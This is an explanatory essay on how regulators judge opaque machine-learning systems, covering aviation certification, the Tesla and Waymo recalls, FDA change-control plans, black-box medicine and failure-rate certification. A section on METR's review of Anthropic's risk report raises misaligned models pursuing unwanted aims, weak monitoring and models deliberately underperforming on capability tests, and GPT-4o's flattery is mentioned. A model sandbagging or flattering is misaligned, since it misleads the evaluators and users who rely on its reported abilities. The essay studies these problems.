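Engineers can trace each line of the program that runs a neural network to a requirement such as "calculate a weighted sum". But those lines are only the general mechanism, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE for a meeting with the US regulator, describes a network's low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

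The coverage check also becomes almost meaningless, because a network's program runs the same lines for every input. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out that a single test can reach 100% coverage. They work for the aircraft companies Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

Developers can still write requirements for a network's outputs and test whether it meets them. But they cannot trace each part of the network back to a requirement, which would show that it does nothing the requirements don't call for. In the hand-written alarm, the maintenance condition stands out because every other condition has a stated purpose. No weight in a trained network has a stated purpose, so reviewers have no reason to question the one that connects the maintenance switch to the output.

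### Evidence about data and training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes *learning assurance* to replace the evidence that regulators cannot get by reading the model. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new and slightly altered inputs. They document how they chose and labelled the data, show that the data cover the conditions in which the network will operate, and test the network on independent data. They also record how they produced each version of the network, so that investigators can trace a fault to a training run or a dataset.

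According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance also requires developers to show that moving a network from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware does not degrade its behaviour. That check would have caught the clinical repairs that worked in 32-bit arithmetic but failed in 16-bit. Under the guidance, developers should also provide explanations suited to engineers and to pilots, and take additional safety measures where the network's logic cannot be fully understood.

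Good records of the data can reveal some shortcuts before training starts. A table of pneumonia rates by hospital would have warned the developers of the X-ray network about its shortcut. A shortcut like Pomerleau's grass is harder to guard against, because someone has to think to include roads without grass in the list of operating conditions.

EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months and that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal but no second one. It also listed a third version of its technical guidance, released as a draft in June. The draft, which was open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that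 work with little or no human supervision.

SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A ballot on a draft in spring 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in June 2027.

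The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. It will apply to level C and below. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA also plans to exclude those two levels at first. For now, the authorities protect against failures they cannot list mainly by keeping networks out of jobs where a failure could be catastrophic.

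The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants developers to state measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and to show that the installed network has them. The concern is reasonable, because a careful team could follow every step and still train a network that relies on the wrong cue, such as grass, to steer. But measuring the finished network has the same limits as any other testing.

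The FAA has so far preferred to learn from individual projects. In one, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and the pilot makes the decision. It also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can presumably use to calculate the right answer for any test. Few networks that interpret camera images can be checked this way.

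### Tesla's Autopilot recall

American regulators mostly judge a driving system after it is on the road. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate suspected defects and press for a recall. If it doubts that the repair worked, it can open a further inquiry called a recall query.

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In an investigation that began in 2021, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, on the grounds that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but would update the software to resolve the investigation.

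Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened* reports that the update, among other changes, added checks for drivers who used automatic steering away from major highways or when approaching traffic controls, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

On 25 April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. The opening document, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), reports 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy. It also says that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. When NHTSA tested the cars with the camera covered, it could not identify a difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to a finding quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults*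 (2024).

Autopilot uses neural networks to interpret camera images, but the recall was about the warnings and the rules for when drivers may use the feature. Engineers choose those rules and can read them. Even with a complete list of the rules, NHTSA could not have known whether they keep drivers attentive, because that depends on how drivers react to them, which was the hardest thing to predict in this case.

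The 20 crashes alone do not show whether the update worked. If the same cars would have had 40 such crashes without it, the update prevented half of them, but if they would have had 20, it prevented none. NHTSA would need the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, and some assurance that drivers had not changed where they used Autopilot. The test with the covered camera is better evidence on its narrower point, because it compares the old and new software in the same situation.

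By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Regulators can easily count updated cars, but that count doesn't measure the update's effect. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on the effect by late 2026.

A separate NHTSA investigation deals more directly with the networks, examining crashes in which Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving feature did not alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that NHTSA has raised this investigation to a level that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The article is mainly about a Tesla that killed a woman in her Texas home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators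 found that he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator. Regulators who judge a model by its record therefore have to establish which failures the model caused.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's taxis have no driver to blame or monitor. On 22 September 2025, one of them passed a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped with its red lights flashing, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of these happened after Waymo had assured it about software updates in a letter of 5 November.

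Waymo finished updating all the affected cars on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Austin recorded a 20th violation on 1 December. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

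On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars for the fault it had already tried to fix. By late January the number of violations in Austin had reached 23, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

At least three things may have gone wrong. The cars may have failed to recognise a school bus or its signals, which is a task for learned perception. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that had stopped or were stopping and then set off too early. It also mentions features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, so a deliberate design choice may have contributed.

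The third possible cause was human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Updating the car's perception would not have corrected the worker's answer, although a car that recognised the signals with confidence might not have sent the question.

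NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars on 6 November 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and has not concluded that the remedy failed.

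A fix can greatly reduce the rate of incidents even if most of them happen after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars had 30 incidents in 20 million miles before the update and 40 in 80 million miles after it. The rate would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.5 per million miles even though there were more incidents after the update. The later incidents do show that the update did not eliminate the problem.

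*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Austin alone had been recording about four violations a month, so at the old rate it would have recorded around 16 in four months of school. If cameras and police were still catching violations as before, zero citations is good evidence that something improved. But it doesn't show whether the cause was better perception, a changed rule, better-trained remote workers or routes that avoid school buses. Judging whether the problem could return in another city requires knowing the cause.

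The comparison with human drivers also has some support, since five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But a fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how many they passed.

### Approving changes before they happen

Waymo and the Austin district never agreed on a test that the repair had to pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to set such tests in advance for medical devices that use machine learning. A company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply again, which would be slow if the company retrains its model every few months. A law of December 2022 lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as each change passes the plan's tests.

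The FDA's December 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the changes the company intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The second part includes the data, the performance a new version must reach and the procedure for releasing it. The company records a version that misses the target as a failure and does not release it. All changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a plan for a program that detects pneumonia could cover retraining it for a new scanner but not retraining it to diagnose cancer.

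The plan sets which kinds of changes are allowed and how they are tested, without requiring anyone to understand how retraining altered the weights. The protection this gives depends on what the tests measure. A plan that requires only a minimum score would allow a new version that detects seven collapsed lungs the old one missed but misses four the old one caught. A plan could also limit how many previously detected cases the new version misses, or set separate targets for the patients in most danger.

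A company can also pass by testing enough versions. If a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of appearing better on a test, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such versions will. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring fresh test data or limiting how often the company uses the same set. The plan offers less protection against new kinds of fault, such as the flattery in GPT-4o, because a company can only set targets for problems it has thought of.

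### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most capable language models face a harder version of this problem, because the models do many tasks and the worst failures may never have happened. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers do not want, was low in its models as of July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026.

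METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

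Evaluators can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out a harmful plan. This argument suits a black box because it doesn't depend on knowing the model's aims. Evaluators can give the model the tasks the plan requires and see whether it succeeds. This is easier than showing that the model has no harmful aim, because such an aim might appear only in situations that no tester has created. Aviation authorities rely on a similar argument when they restrict networks to levels C and D, where a failure can do only limited harm.

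Capability tests can still underestimate a model. Evaluators may give it poor tools or instructions, and a misaligned model might do badly on purpose. The argument also weakens as models improve. If the next model can carry out the plan, the old finding no longer applies, and Anthropic would have to rely on the evidence about aims and safeguards that METR found inadequate.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

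Some philosophers think it is wrong to require that people understand how a model works. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use both drugs because experience and trials have shown that the drugs help. London argues that medicine should judge a model the same way, by carefully testing how accurate and reliable it is at a specific task.

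A plausible explanation can also mislead regulators. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart-attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The reasoning was plausible, and the drugs did suppress the heartbeats. But in a large trial, patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo. The trial revealed a harm that a regulator would have missed by relying on the explanation.

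Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma apply computational reliabilism to medicine in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They list evidence for reliability, including formal checks and tests, expert knowledge, and a record of past successes and failures. They doubt that transparency solves the problem, because the tools that explain a model also need justification. They add that even a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do, since that also depends on the patient's values and interests.

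The usual reply is that a drug trial relies on stable conditions. Every pill contains the same molecule, and future patients' bodies work much like those of the patients in the trial. A model's conditions can change much faster. The COVID-19 tree, for example, did well in Wuhan but badly in the Netherlands. Developers also replace models every few months, so one version's record may be a poor guide to the next. Some users deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, a problem that drugs don't face.

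Drug regulators also know more than the reply suggests. Grapefruit juice, for example, blocks an enzyme that breaks down certain cholesterol drugs. Because doctors understand this part of the mechanism, they can warn patients about other drugs that depend on the same enzyme without running a trial of every combination. Nobody could have made a similar prediction about the pneumonia network for a new combination of test results.

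Conditions are not perfectly stable for drugs either. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and rare side effects often appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. Regulators respond by monitoring drugs after approval and withdrawing some of them. They could treat models the same way. The comparison works reasonably well for a fixed version of a model that does one task in one hospital, with regular checks of its results, but much less well for a chatbot that millions of people use for many different tasks.

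The comparison also implies a higher standard of testing than most models meet. Researchers usually measure a model's accuracy on old records, whereas a drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the treatment. The asthma rule would have passed a test on old records. A trial that sent patients home on the model's advice might have exposed it, if the trial included enough people with asthma. London's argument is therefore strongest for models that have been through trials, and it gives little support to approving a model because it scored well on old records.

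### A proposal to certify failure rates

Regulators who rely on measured reliability need to decide how much is enough. Levy and Perl note that the EU's AI Act and the main American guidance both require developers to manage risk, but neither gives a number for acceptable risk or a way to check it. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the model must meet it. The developer would then sample from that range and calculate an upper bound on the model's failure rate. The model would receive a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ.

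They illustrate this with a network that detects pedestrians for automatic braking. The regulator divides the total risk among conditions such as glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise:

total risk ≈ Σ (how often the condition occurs × failure rate in that condition)

In an invented example, noise affects every image and causes failures in one in 10 million. Glare affects 2% of images and causes failures in one in 100,000 of those, while scratches affect 0.1% of images and cause failures in one in 1,000 of those. Per million images, noise therefore causes 0.1 failures, glare 0.2 and scratches 1. The rarest condition accounts for most of the calculated risk, so a developer would know to work on scratches first. The total omits any condition that nobody listed, such as fog, however often it causes failures.

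The proposal has advantages. Somebody has to state publicly how many failures are acceptable, other people can repeat the test, and a new version of the model has to pass it again. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers would be easier to judge if a regulator had set a maximum rate of illegal passes beforehand.

But the statistics cannot support the limit that Levy and Perl choose for braking, which they take from aviation: a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, with 99% confidence. They write that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, lets the developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they do not give the result. For a model that shows no failures at all, the formula is

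n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.01. This gives 4.6/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. A less cautious formula, the 99% version of the rule of three, still requires 4.6 billion independent images without a failure.

Their tool, RoMA, avoids some of this sampling by calculating how much of its fitted bell curve lies beyond the point of failure. For a failure rate of one in a billion, that point is six standard deviations above the average. In 1,000 samples, only one or two are likely to be even three standard deviations above the average, so testing whether the samples follow a bell curve gives almost no information about the distribution near the point of failure.

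The evidence for the tool's accuracy comes from failures much more common than one in a billion. In one test on language models with random typing errors, it estimated robustness at 94.44% when the exact figure was 94.61%. The gap of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

The certificate also measures only part of safety. The procedure starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, then estimates how often glare or noise would change the answer. A network that misses 2% of pedestrians in clear images, but never changes its answer when the image gets worse, would have a measured failure rate of zero. The limit is also set per hour of driving, while the test counts altered images. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and Levy and Perl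 do not explain how many misclassified images amount to one failure to brake.

Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept and report no measurements from a real system. They acknowledge that an unsafe model could receive a certificate if random sampling misses a narrow but catastrophic fault, and that the certificate covers only the chosen conditions.

Their two stages would be more practical with a less demanding limit on failures and simpler statistics. To show with 99% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, a developer needs about 4,600 independent cases without a failure, drawn from actual use and including cases that are hard for the model. A regulator could reasonably require that for a program that sorts job applications or flags X-rays for a second look, but the same limit would permit far too many failures in a braking system.
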